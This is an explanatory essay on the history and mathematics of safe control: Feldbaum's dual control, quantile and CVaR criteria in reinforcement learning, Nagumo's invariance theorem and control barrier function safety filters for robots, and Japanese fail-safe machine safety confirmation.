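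The last step is easy because no later step can use what is learned there, so the cautious input is optimal. The step before it requires an average over every observation that its input might produce. Mukha and Kako, in *Dual Control of Multidimensional-Matrix Stochastic Objects*, explain that the second-to-last step is the only one where the function to be averaged has an explicit formula. For earlier steps, that function is available only at separate points, and the number of variables grows with the length of the task.

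Feldbaum met this obstacle in an apparently simple example. The measurements were yᵢ = (uᵢ + vᵢ − μ)², with random disturbances vᵢ and one unknown number μ, and the aim was to make the last measurement as small as possible on average. Fradkov and Polyak's *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR* recounts that the calculations were too complicated for Feldbaum to give the algorithm explicitly.

Wang, Colin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, found a case that they could solve exactly for two steps. The best input is −θ, where θ is unknown, and an observation of θu plus noise of variance 1 follows each input. If θ̂ is the estimate and P its variance, the best first input minimises

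u² + 2θ̂u + P/(1 + Pu²).

The first two terms favour the input −θ̂, and the last favours a large input in either direction. With θ̂ = 0 and P = 2, a certainty-equivalent controller would apply no input, but u = ±0.71 minimises the expected total cost, lowering it from 8 to 7.5. With θ̂ = 0 and P at or below 1, the best first input is zero, because probing would not lower the expected total cost.

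For longer tasks, Wang and colleagues reapply the two-step solution at every step. They report encouraging results in a ten-step comparison with five other methods, but caution that no approximation is certain to beat the others on long tasks.

*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates Feldbaum's idea with what machine-learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes its own future observations into account when it plans. This match in substance does not show whether the first researchers to use the newer name had learned the idea from Feldbaum.

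### Dual control in recent work on safe exploration

Probing can break a system, and *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) points out that most versions of dual control do not guarantee that exploration will respect safety limits. The framework keeps Feldbaum's trade-off between doing the task and reducing uncertainty, but allows a controller to explore only when the manoeuvre is provably safe, worthwhile and within a set budget. It also separates unknown quantities that a controller can learn by probing, such as a tyre's grip on the road, from randomness that no observation removes. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) cites this framework alongside research on shielding and guaranteed exploration.

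*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses the lack of strong exploration guarantees for active learning in model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The paper notes that such learning is still largely heuristic.

In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an exact solution for a class of linear systems by replacing Feldbaum's average with a worst case, in which an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbances and the unknown effect of the input. The controller adds a random component to its input while data are scarce, then switches to certainty equivalence once it has enough. In Feldbaum's version, an optimal controller never needs to randomise. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) helps to explain the difference. There, the controller may not know whether a positive input pushes the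 system up or down. Any fixed push is wrong in one of the two cases, while a random push with a mean of zero has the same average effect in both.

The problem and its vocabulary come from dual control, and these papers add safety checks. Feldbaum's original algorithm still requires too much computation for most of the systems they cover.

### Cover-to-cover translation

English-speaking researchers could read Feldbaum's articles soon after they appeared in Russian. All scientific articles in *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* have been translated into English since 1956, according to the journal's *Aims and scope*, and the translations appear in a companion journal, *Automation and Remote Control*. The first part of Feldbaum's series appeared there in April 1961, seven months after the Russian original, and an English edition of his book on optimal control followed in 1965.

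This was part of a much larger effort. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017), drawing on the historian Michael Gordin, describes how American scientists in the early Cold War faced a mass of Russian papers that few could read. In 1947, only 17 American high schools taught Russian. Computer translation failed to solve the problem, but Consultants Bureau made translated journals profitable by paying translators $4 per thousand words when the industry standard was $12. CRL's library record for *Automation and remote control* lists the company with the Instrument Society of America and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gordin suggests that such translations helped make English the main language of science, because researchers elsewhere could follow both American and Soviet work by learning one language.

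*Information on translations of russian technical journals* (1961) reports a complaint made at an American control conference that Soviet engineers knew more about American work than Americans knew about Soviet work. The Instrument Society of America replied that it had been translating four leading Russian journals for three years but had found very few subscribers.

Dual control was nevertheless clearly absorbed into English-language research. Bar-Shalom and Tse cite Feldbaum for the central concept, and Wang and colleagues cite the English translation of his first article. Fradkov and Polyak note that a 2001 collection included Feldbaum's work among 25 seminal papers in control. Math-Net.Ru lists only one paper citing the first article, perhaps partly because the journal asks authors writing in English to cite the translation. A citation count for the Russian original can therefore miss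 most of an article's influence.

Translation probably helped dual control spread, but the idea also had a memorable name and addressed a problem that engineers everywhere recognised. By contrast, a 1970 book on pattern recognition by Aizerman and colleagues, which Fradkov and Polyak describe as full of inspiring ideas, never appeared in English. A fair test of translation's effect would compare many such pairs of translated and untranslated works.

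### The probability problem and the quantile problem

An aircraft designer may have to promise that a vehicle will come within a certain distance of its target on 95% of flights, which a good average distance does not guarantee. Kibzun (2014), in *Методы решения задач стохастического программирования с квантильным критерием*, gives this kind of requirement for high accuracy with a specified reliability as a reason to use a quantile instead of the mean.

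Let L(u, X) be the loss when the designer chooses strategy u and the random conditions turn out to be X. There are two ways to pose the problem:

- In the probability problem, the designer fixes an acceptable loss φ and chooses u to maximise P(L(u, X) ≤ φ).
- In the quantile problem, the designer fixes a probability α and chooses u to minimise the smallest φ for which P(L(u, X) ≤ φ) ≥ α.

Suppose guidance system A lands 5 km from the target with probability 0.90 and 20 km away with probability 0.10. System B lands 10 km away with probability 0.97 and 50 km away with probability 0.03. At a required reliability of 95%, the miss distance is at most 20 km for A and 10 km for B, so B is the better choice under the quantile criterion. If the designer instead fixes the distance at 10 km, A lands within it 90% of the time and B 97%, so B is also better under the probability criterion. A has the smaller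 average miss, at 6.5 km against 11.2 km.

The α-quantile of a strategy's loss is at most φ exactly when the strategy keeps the loss within φ with probability at least α. A method for one of the two problems can therefore solve the other by trying successive values of φ or α.

Later work on quantile optimisation cites two articles that E. Raik published in the proceedings of the Estonian Academy of Sciences, one on the quantile function in 1971 and one on both kinds of problem in 1972. The earliest known version of the idea is a quantile problem that Shinji Kataoka posed in English in the journal *Econometrica* in 1963, for the special case of normally distributed coefficients. Banks began using the same measure in the 1990s as value at risk, with no evident influence from Raik. On present evidence, the criterion was invented independently more than once.

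The distinctive Soviet contribution was to develop methods for applying the quantile criterion to flight. V. V. Malyshev and Andrey Kibzun published a book on high-precision control of flight vehicles in Moscow in 1987. Kan and Kibzun (1990), in *Optimal control of a linear system according to a quantile criterion*, applied the criterion to systems that change over time, and Kan (2001) returned to the subject in *Control Optimization by the Quantile Criterion*. Kibzun and Khromova, in *On stochastic system position correction by quantile criterion*, consider a single corrective pulse that must move a system to a new position in the shortest time despite random interference. The research continues at the Moscow Aviation Institute, where Akmaeva (2026) uses random sampling in *Application of the Monte Carlo method to quantile optimization problems*. Outside aerospace, Norkin (1993), in *The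 analysis and optimization of probability functions*, addresses the probability problem for safety domains and risk control in complex systems.

Kibzun describes the quantile as much harder to optimise than the mean. With 100 equally likely scenarios and α = 0.95, the designer can disregard any five and must minimise the worst loss in the other 95. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five. Kibzun and Kan's confidence method generalises this approach by looking for a set of conditions with probability α and a strategy whose worst loss within that set is as small as possible. Heger's milder worst-case criterion of 1994 is based on a similar idea.

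### From the quantile to CVaR

Suppose a strategy has a 90% chance of losing 0, an 8% chance of losing 10 and a 2% chance of losing 100. The chance of losing at most 0 is 90%, and at most 10 is 98%, so the 95% quantile is 10. The worst 5% of outcomes are the 2% with a loss of 100 and another 3% with a loss of 10. The CVaR is their average loss, (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10)/0.05 = 46.

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev made CVaR practical to optimise in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000). They showed that it is the minimum, over all thresholds c, of

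c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/(1 − α).

In the example, c = 0 gives 56, c = 10 gives 46 and c = 20 gives 52. The minimum is the CVaR, and the threshold that produces it is the quantile. A program can therefore adjust c and the strategy together, without first working out which outcomes belong to the tail. If the loss is a convex function of the strategy, the whole expression is convex too, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. With a finite list of scenarios and linear losses, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve even when it is very large. No such general simplification exists for minimizing the quantile. Since CVaR is never below the quantile, a strategy with a low CVaR also has a low quantile.

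Uryasev connects this work to the Russian research. In 1998 he and Kibzun published *Differentiability of Probability Function*, on a technical question central to the probability problem, so he knew the Russian approach before 2000. The formula replaces the quantile with a quantity that is easier to handle, so it does not solve the Russian quantile problem itself. Most likely, Uryasev took the problem from the Russian research and the formula was a new approach to it.

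Russian researchers appear to use CVaR under another name, the "integral quantile". In *The optimization problem of the production with the quantile criterion*, Kibzun and Chernobrovov minimise an integral quantile for ground-based space systems and use the result as an upper bound on the ordinary quantile. CVaR fits both the name and the use, because it is the average of all the quantiles above level α and is therefore at least as large as the quantile at α. Someone searching in English for CVaR could easily miss their paper.

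Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 formula directly, and both of the papers described here cite them. For a fixed c, the formula contains only an ordinary average, which an agent can minimise if its state includes the loss it has already suffered. With α = 0.95 and c = 10, an agent that has lost 8 so far can lose another 2 without penalty, after which each further unit counts 20 times. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this construction for MDPs with known probabilities in 2011. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014), Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh built learning algorithms on the same formula, adjusting c and the policy together from sampled trips. Morimura and colleagues had already calculated CVaR differently in 2010, by averaging the tail of a learned return distribution.

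The older Russian work on controlling a system by its quantile has no comparable link to reinforcement learning. Kan and Kibzun's 1990 article and Kan's 2001 article each appeared in English in the same year as in Russian, in the same translated journal that had published Feldbaum's articles. But researchers who wanted to control the tail of a loss already had a formula that was easier to compute.

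## Nagumo's theorem of 1942 and the safety filters built on it

A quantile criterion accepts a small chance of a large loss. Near a wall or a person, a designer may instead require that a machine starting in a safe set of states never leave it. Mathematicians call such a set invariant. *Über die Lage der Integralkurven gewöhnlicher Differentialgleichungen* (Nagumo, 1942) shows when a set has this property. Nagumo worked at the Imperial University of Osaka and published the paper in German in the *Proceedings of the Physico-Mathematical Society of Japan*. French and American mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970. Engineers now use it in safety filters, which check each action that a controller or a learned policy proposes and change it if necessary.

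### The condition at the boundary

Suppose a system moves according to ẋ = f(x), where f(x) is the direction and speed of its motion in state x. If the safe set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, a continuous path can leave it only by crossing that boundary. Nagumo's theorem therefore needs a condition only at the boundary. The system can stay in the set if f(x) does not point outward at any boundary point.

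At a corner it is less obvious what "outward" means. The modern statement uses the tangent cone, which Bouligand and Severi introduced independently in the early 1930s, according to *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*. For a closed set C and a point x in it, the cone is

T(x) = {v : lim inf dist(x + sv, C)/s = 0 as s → 0 from above},

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of C. A direction v belongs to the cone if there are arbitrarily short steps s along v that end in C or miss it by an amount that is negligible compared with the step.

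The cone contains every direction at a point away from the boundary, half of them at a straight wall, and a quarter in the corner of a rectangular room. In a round room with a radius of 1 m, a step along the tangent to the wall ends outside the room. A 10 cm step ends 5 mm outside, or 5% of its length, and a 1 cm step ends 0.05 mm outside, or 0.5%. This ratio goes to zero as the step shrinks, so moving along the wall is allowed.

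### When every solution stays

In the English version that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) published as *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, the first theorem of Nagumo's paper assumes only that f is continuous. Under that assumption, from each point of the set, some solution stays inside for at least a short time if and only if the set contains points, arbitrarily soon afterwards, that the system could reach by moving at almost exactly the velocity f. For a set that does not change over time, this is equivalent to requiring f(x) to lie in the cone T(x), which Nagumo's paper does not use.

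Nagumo's theorem guarantees only that some solution stays in the safe set, so a system that meets its condition can still leave. Suppose the safe set is x ≤ 0 and the velocity is 2√x for positive x and zero otherwise. The velocity at the boundary is zero, which the condition allows, and a system that starts there can stay there forever. But x = t² also satisfies the equation from the same starting point, and it leaves the set at once.

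Nagumo's sixth theorem excludes such cases with the bound

|f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ K|x − x*|,

where x is outside the set, x* is the nearest point inside it and K is a constant. In the example, the velocity 2√x divided by the distance x grows without limit near the boundary, so no K is large enough. When the bound holds, every solution that starts in the set stays there. Modern papers usually make a stronger assumption that is easier to state. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021), for example, requires a unique solution from each starting point. The closed set is then invariant if and only if f(x) lies in the tangent cone at every boundary point.

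Engineers often describe the safe set by a smooth function h that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h as the system moves. This form of the condition requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. For a wall at x = 1, h = (1 − x)³ has the correct signs, but its slope at the wall is zero, so ḣ is zero there even for a robot driving straight through.

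### Found again around 1970

Bony (1969), in *Principe du maximum, inégalité de Harnack et unicité du problème de Cauchy*, reached the result while studying how the maximum of a solution to certain partial differential equations spreads from one point to others, for which he needed to know which paths stay in a closed set. Instead of a cone, the paper uses balls that touch the set from outside. A vector is normal to the set if it points from the point of contact towards the centre of such a ball. If the velocity changes smoothly enough and its scalar product with every normal is *négatif*, the system cannot leave the set. In French mathematics *négatif* includes zero, and Bony adds *strictement* to exclude it. A reader who translated the word as "negative" would think the theorem ruled out motion along the boundary.

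Bony's 11-entry bibliography does not include Nagumo. Haïm Brezis published a three-page paper on the subject in English in 1970. In *A generalization of Peano's existence theorem and flow invariance*, Crandall (1972) proved that a solution stays in a closed set for some time if the distance from x + sf(x) to the set shrinks faster than s. This is Nagumo's first theorem for laws that do not change over time, with a condition that looks slightly stronger because it covers all short steps. Hartman (1972) used the same distance condition in *On invariant sets and on a theorem of Ważewski*. The American Mathematical Society's reference lists for both articles omit Nagumo.

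Historical accounts are consistent with the later authors having been unaware of Nagumo's paper, though missing citations alone do not prove it. *Flow-invariant sets* (1989) credits Nagumo with the early results and describes the work of Bony, Brezis, Crandall, Hartman and Yorke as independent. It also credits Redheffer with showing in 1972 how Bony's and Brezis's conditions are related. Eftekharinasab and Horidko (2024), in *On a generalization of the Nagumo–Brezis theorem*, also credit Nagumo with the first necessary and sufficient conditions.

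Within a few years, mathematicians began to credit Nagumo again. Redheffer had named the theorems after Bony and Brezis in a 1972 article, but he cited Nagumo's 1942 paper in *Matrix differential equations* (1975). In *Invariant Polygonal Domains for Multivalued Functional Differential Equations* (1981), Turinici called Nagumo's theorem the classical result and listed Bony, Brezis and Crandall under "see also". Aubin and Cellina put Nagumo's name in the title of the opening chapter of *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*. For control engineers, Blanchini reviewed the wider literature on invariant sets in *Set invariance in control* (1999), with 178 references.

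In the 2000s, researchers who wanted to prove that software-controlled machines were safe introduced "barrier certificates". Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) write in *Control Barrier Functions* that these researchers, too, seem to have arrived at Nagumo's theorem independently.

Nagumo's theorem therefore counts as a result that others reinvented several times before it was absorbed into later work. The paper's being in German only weakly explains this, since many mathematicians could read German. It was also published in Japan during the war, and its vocabulary was unusual. Nagumo called a set *zulässig* (admissible) if some solution stays in it and *majorant* if every solution does, so a search for "invariant" would find neither term. The Japanese index CiNii still lists the paper's language as English.

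Menner and Lavretsky's 2024 translation makes the proofs accessible, but it omits a useful reference. A footnote in the German text cites articles that Masuo Hukuhara published in Japanese in 1931 and 1932, on the line of work that Nagumo was extending. The translation lists only Hukuhara's later articles in French. It also mistranslates *abhängige* (dependent) as "independent" in another footnote, but this does not affect the theorems.

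### From the boundary to the whole safe set

A rule that applies only at the boundary is hard to use in a machine. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a wall at x = 1 and checks its position every 0.1 seconds. At x = 0.95 the rule does not yet apply, and by the next check the robot would be at x = 1.05. *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives this kind of difficulty as the reason for control barrier functions, which extend the rule to the whole set.

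The extended condition is

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. On the boundary h is zero, so this reduces to ḣ ≥ 0 and Nagumo's theorem guarantees that the system stays in the set. Inside the set, where Nagumo requires nothing, h may fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. Multiplying by e^(αt) shows how much this achieves. The rate of change of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which is never negative, so

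h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

The margin can shrink towards zero but cannot reach it in a finite time.

For the robot and the wall, let h = 1 − x, the remaining distance in metres. Its rate of change is −v, where v is the robot's speed towards the wall. At x = 0.8 with α = 2, the condition is −v ≥ −2 × 0.2, so the speed may not exceed 0.4 m/s. At x = 0.9 the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at x = 0.99 it is 0.02 m/s. A robot that starts 20 cm from the wall and always moves at the limit is still 2.7 cm away after one second. A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later.

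The condition also works outside the set. If the wall is only a line on the floor and an error carries the robot to x = 1.05, then h = −0.05 and the robot must move back at 0.1 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues point out that a controller that obeys the condition will bring the system back after noise or modelling errors push it out. The boundary condition alone does not ensure this.

Earlier versions of control barrier functions required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which would stop the robot from approaching the wall at all, even from the far side of the room. The condition ḣ ≥ −h, the special case with α = 1, already existed in viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping systems within limits. Ames and colleagues replace αh with any increasing function α(h) with α(0) = 0. The condition is then no more restrictive than necessary, in the sense that if some controller can keep the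 system inside a closed and bounded set, and the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary, then h satisfies the condition for some α(h). A particular choice of α(h) can still slow the robot more than the task requires.

### Changing an action as little as possible

A designer could build these limits into a new controller, but a filter can add them to an existing one. At each moment the policy proposes an action u₀, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

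minimise |u − u₀|² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

If u₀ meets the condition, the filter does not change it. At x = 0.8, for example, the filter keeps a proposed speed of 0.3 m/s but reduces 0.7 m/s to 0.4 m/s.

In two dimensions, the filter changes only the part of the motion that matters. Suppose the policy proposes 0.7 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it. When the action is a velocity, the solution is

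u = u₀ + max(0, −∇h·u₀ − αh) ∇h/|∇h|²,

where ∇h, the gradient, points away from the wall. The proposed action exceeds the limit by 0.3 m/s, so the filter subtracts 0.3 from the motion towards the wall and leaves the other component at 0.5. This formula is quick to compute, but it covers a single condition with no limits on the action. With several conditions, a computer has to solve a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with a squared objective and linear constraints.

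*Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) uses a filter closer to Nagumo's original geometry. The filter projects the velocity from an ordinary controller onto a cone of safe velocities.

### Training a humanoid robot with a filter

If a filter corrects a policy's actions only after training, the policy has not learned the limits and may keep proposing unsafe actions. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) applies the filter during training instead. The simulated robot carries out the corrected action, and an additional reward term favours proposals that need no correction. Once the policy has learned to propose safe actions, the researchers remove the filter.

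They compared versions of the method on a two-dimensional navigation task, then trained a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, in simulation to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. They transferred the policies to the real robot without further training. With no filter running, the robot completed both tasks under sequences of commands that would have made an ordinary policy fail.

Their theorem concerns the error that comes from simulating in steps. For a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, they prove that after k steps of length Δt

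h(k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏh(0) − μ/(αΔt),

provided that αΔt is above 0 and at most 1 and the robot stays within some bounded region. Here μ is the largest error in any step from treating h as a straight line. For the flat wall h is a straight line, so μ = 0. With α = 2 and steps of 0.01 seconds, the longest that Yang and colleagues describe as typical, at least 98% of the gap remains after each step.

If the boundary is curved, the guarantee still allows the robot to end up slightly outside it. In a round room with a radius of 1 m, let h be 1 minus the squared distance from the centre. At speeds up to 1 m/s, each step of 0.01 seconds adds an error of at most 0.0001, and the last term is 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005, so the robot could end up about 2.5 mm outside. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this distance rises to about 25 mm.

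This theorem covers the filtered robot in a simplified model, such as one that tracks the position of the body but not every joint. It does not cover the trained policy after researchers remove the filter. The tests on the G1 are good evidence that a policy can learn to stay within the limits in the situations it trained on. In an unfamiliar situation, an unfiltered policy may still produce an unsafe action, and nothing will correct it. Keeping the filter would retain the protection, but the robot would need accurate measurements and enough computing power to run the filter at every step.

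### A wrong model

A filter computes ḣ from a model of the machine, so an error in the model makes the speed limit wrong. Suppose the floor slopes so that the robot drifts towards the line at 0.1 m/s in addition to its commanded speed. The filter permits a command of 2h, so the real speed is 2h + 0.1. The robot is still moving outward when it reaches the line, and it stops at h = −0.05, 5 cm past the line. With α = 10 it would stop only 1 cm past, but the filter would also allow 2 m/s at 20 cm from the line.

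If the designer knows the largest possible drift, they can subtract it from the speed limit, which lowers the limit at x = 0.8 from 0.4 to 0.3 m/s. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) gives the general form of Nagumo's theorem for this case, which requires every direction the disturbances could produce to lie in the tangent cone. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) uses a stricter cone and proves that a system whose motion lies in it can tolerate small disturbances of a certain class. Nagumo's third theorem had already used a strict inequality at the boundary, but to ensure that every solution stays inside rather than to allow for errors. None of these results helps if the real disturbance is larger than the designer assumed.

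### Conflicting constraints

Two safety conditions can each be reasonable but together permit no action. Suppose the robot is at x = 0.8, and a vehicle 0.2 m behind it is approaching at 1 m/s. With α = 2 for both hazards, the wall limits the robot to 0.4 m/s, but staying clear of the vehicle requires at least 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 m/s, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Raising α to 3 would permit any speed from 0.4 to 0.6 m/s, but this only postpones the problem, because the vehicle reaches the wall in 0.4 seconds. The robot needed to move aside earlier, but the two conditions were designed separately and did not require it to.

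Engineers often let the program break the less important condition for a penalty, so that it always returns an action. That condition is then no longer guaranteed when the danger is greatest. Conflicts between conditions are much more numerous when several robots must avoid one another. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites work that tries to resolve these conflicts by arranging the safety rules in layers.

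### Finding h

The distance to the wall worked as h because the robot could change its speed instantly. A real robot has to brake. At x = 0.8 and 1 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 2 m/s², it needs 25 cm to stop and has only 20. The distance is still positive, but a collision is already unavoidable. For a robot moving towards the wall, a suitable function subtracts the braking distance:

h = 1 − x − v²/4,

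which here is −0.05. It excludes states from which no action can prevent the accident, much as the backward marking in Miyazaki and Kobayashi's penalty-avoiding algorithm does for a finite list of states.

Few machines have a simple formula for the set of states in which they can be kept safe. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* starts with the set the designer wants to protect and shrinks it by adding a series of conditions. The aim is a smaller set that the machine can always stay inside despite its limited inputs. Such a set has other uses; a Korean study, for example, tunes controllers within one.

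Another approach is to propose a function and then check it. *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2022) does this with algebraic methods, which can also construct candidates. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) checks functions that a ReLU neural network has learned. These functions are made of flat pieces joined at creases, where h has no single gradient and the smooth condition does not apply. The method therefore uses the tangent cone instead, which also covers sets with corners.

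## Japanese machine safety: motion permitted only while safety is confirmed

A safety filter can correct an action only if it has reliable information about the positions of the machine and the people around it. If the sensor supplying that information fails, safety depends on what the machine does without a signal. In the 1980s Noboru Sugimoto of Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety and Koichi Futsuhara of Nippon Signal, a railway signalling company, built a theory of machine safety around this problem. A hazard-detection system (危険検出型) stops the machine when a sensor detects danger. A safety-confirmation system (安全確認型) lets the machine move only while a signal shows that it is safe. The two can behave identically while the sensors work, but if a sensor stops sending a signal, the hazard-detection system lets the machine keep running and the safety-confirmation system stops it.

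### The condition for permission

In *Principle and Logic of Safety in Man-Machine System*, Sugimoto (1988) considers one worker and one machine that take turns in a shared space. Let H = 1 when the worker is in that space and M = 1 when the machine's moving parts are there. An accident requires both at once, so the work is safe if H ∧ M = 0 at every moment, where ∧ means "and".

The machine has no direct access to H and has to rely on a signal. Let C = 1 when a sensor confirms that the worker is outside the shared space. The signal must satisfy

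C ≤ 1 − H,

so permission may be present only if safety is actually present. The machine then moves only when it has both a command and a confirmation:

M = (command) ∧ C.

If the worker is in the space, H = 1, which forces C to 0 and therefore M to 0, whatever the command. The condition treats the two possible errors differently:

| Worker in the shared space | Confirmation signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
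| No | on | the machine may run |
| No | off | needless stop |
| Yes | off | necessary stop |
| Yes | on | forbidden |

Sugimoto also requires that no fault in the equipment cause a dangerous movement. Engineers call a device fail-safe if its faults lead only to the safe state, which here means a stop.

### A broken sensor under both designs

Suppose a worker enters a robot cell once a day, for five minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the sensor is broken on 1 day in 100. Over 1,000 days, the sensor is broken on 10.

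With hazard detection, the robot runs as usual on those days, and the worker walks in 10 times while it is moving. If one in five of these entries ends in a collision, there are two accidents and no lost production. With safety confirmation, the robot stands still for all 10 days, so there are no accidents, but the factory loses 80 hours of work. The worker would have been in the cell for only 50 minutes, so more than 79 hours of the stoppage were needless.

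In practice the comparison favours confirmation more than this, because people notice the fault when the robot won't start. If a technician repairs it within an hour, the loss falls to 10 hours. A fault that doesn't stop the robot lasts until someone tests the sensor. Sugimoto and Fukaya (1990), in *Safety Control Technology Based on the Principles of Safety*, note that broken hazard-detection hardware cannot signal danger, so it needs checking before work starts and at regular intervals.

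Real sensors seldom fail in only one direction. Sugimoto, Umezaki and colleagues (1996), in *Fundamental Structure of Safety Control System*, therefore define a ratio η, the probability of a dangerous failure divided by the probability of a safe one. They regard ordinary electronic circuits, including computers, as symmetric, with η = 1. For the same 10 days with a broken sensor, the ratio gives:

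| Type of sensor | Days with a dangerous entry | Days with the robot stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard detection, every fault silent | 10 | 0 |
| Symmetric faults, η = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly safe faults, η = 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Ideal confirmation, η = 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 10. The choice of design turns accidents into stoppages but does not make the sensor any more reliable.

### A signal that fails towards a stop

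The sensor has to produce the confirmation signal directly, for example from a button that the worker presses while standing outside the shared space. Sugimoto rules out inverting the output of a person detector so that "nobody detected" becomes "safe". If the detector fails and reports nobody, even a perfect inverter will turn the fault into permission to move.

Sugimoto and colleagues compare two ways of monitoring a danger zone with light. In the first, a beam crosses the zone to a receiver on the far side, and the machine stops if a person, an obstacle or a lamp failure cuts off the light. In the second, the receiver detects light reflected from a person. If the lamp fails or a box hides the person, the result is the same as for an empty zone. Only the crossing beam meets the requirement that the machine move only while safety is confirmed. Reflected light is the suitable signal for confirming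 that a worker is standing in a safe place, because a box could interrupt a crossing beam and be mistaken for the worker.

The permission signal should also require energy to maintain, so that a cut wire or a snapped belt withdraws permission. Transistors, however, can fail in a way that leaves the current on. Sugimoto and Fukaya therefore send the sensor a rapid series of test pulses that imitate danger. A working sensor responds by switching its output off and on, and the next circuit accepts only this alternating signal as permission, so an output stuck on or off stops the machine. The circuit that checks for the alternation must also be fail-safe, but it can be much simpler than the sensor.

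*安全制御のための基本要素*, another chapter of the same 1990 research report, describes an ultrasonic sensor that combines both ideas. The sensor permits motion only if it receives an echo from a fixed reflector and no echo from a person or obstacle. The reflector's echo shows that the sensor is working, but the sensor could still miss a person who reflected too little sound.

The worker also needs confirmation that the machine has stopped before reaching into it, since a motor can keep turning after its power goes off. Sakai, Futsuhara and colleagues (1994), in *A Construction Method of Safety Work System Based on Confirming Rotation Stop*, propose a fail-safe sensor that provides this confirmation.

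### Two workers, slow brakes and the cost of stopping

Sugimoto's first model assumes a single worker. If the worker confirms safety by pressing a button outside the cell, a second person can press it while the first is still inside, and the machine will start. Sugimoto acknowledges this and says such a workplace needs a sensor that confirms the shared space is empty.

The machine also takes time to stop, so the signal must turn off early. Sugimoto and Fukaya extend the monitored zone beyond the machine's reach by (v₁ + v₂)Δt, where v₁ and v₂ are the highest speeds of the person and the machine and Δt is the stopping time. With speeds of 2 and 1 m/s and a stopping time of half a second, the extra width is 1.5 m. As long as nobody moves faster than the designer assumed, a measurement made now guarantees safety for the next half second.

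Sugimoto conceded in 1988 that stopping can be expensive, and suggested new interlocks that would let work continue in stages. The 1996 paper combines both designs. Hazard detection acts first and tries to correct the problem while the machine runs, for example by reducing the fuel to an overheating boiler. If the correction fails, the confirmation signal disappears and the machine stops. A missed warning therefore interrupts production but does not cause an accident.

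In *A Study on the Stop Concept in Machinery Safety*, Tanaka (2015) finds a similar arrangement in a European standard for pressure vessels. Ordinary controls and monitoring keep the pressure below the maximum allowed. A separate safety system must prevent the pressure from exceeding 1.1 times that maximum.

### The original papers and their English versions

In September 1987, Sugimoto, Futsuhara and Masao Mukaidono of Meiji University published the logical theory in Japanese as *安全作業システムの原理とその論理的構造* in the *Transactions of the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan*. Sugimoto's 1988 report is an expanded version with an English abstract. The *Transactions of the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers* published a paper on the "safety confirmation type" in 1988 and Sugimoto and Futsuhara's *安全の原理* ("The principle of safety") in 1990. According to Tanaka, its rule is that people carry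 out a dangerous action only after confirming that it is safe.

English versions appeared almost immediately. Two conference volumes of 1987 contain Sugimoto's *Safety and technology of safety confirmation type co-ordination with robots* and Futsuhara and Sugimoto's *A study of fail-safe technology*. In 1988 *The construction of man machine interface for remote control robot*, also in English, divided a robot's surroundings into zones, with interlocks where people and the robot arm could meet. The English abstract of Sugimoto and Ikeda's *Safety Control Theory Based on the Logic of Safety* (1993) also states the rule that the machine may output energy only while the safety information indicates safety. An English-speaking engineer could have learned the principle without Japanese, although the fullest derivations are in the Japanese papers.

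Part of the logic had been available in English for 20 years. Sugimoto and colleagues call the one-way relation between safety and permission "unate", citing a 1967 paper by Mine and Koga in the *IEEE Transactions on Electronic Computers*.

### European practice and international standards

Railway signalling used the idea even earlier. In a track circuit, which the American engineer William Robinson patented in 1872, a current through the rails holds a relay in the position that allows a clear signal. A train diverts the current and a broken wire interrupts it, so either one sets the signal to stop. Sugimoto acknowledges that fail-safe design has a long history in railway signalling. The new contributions of the 1980s were to state the condition for people and machines that share a workspace, and to work out which sensors satisfy it.

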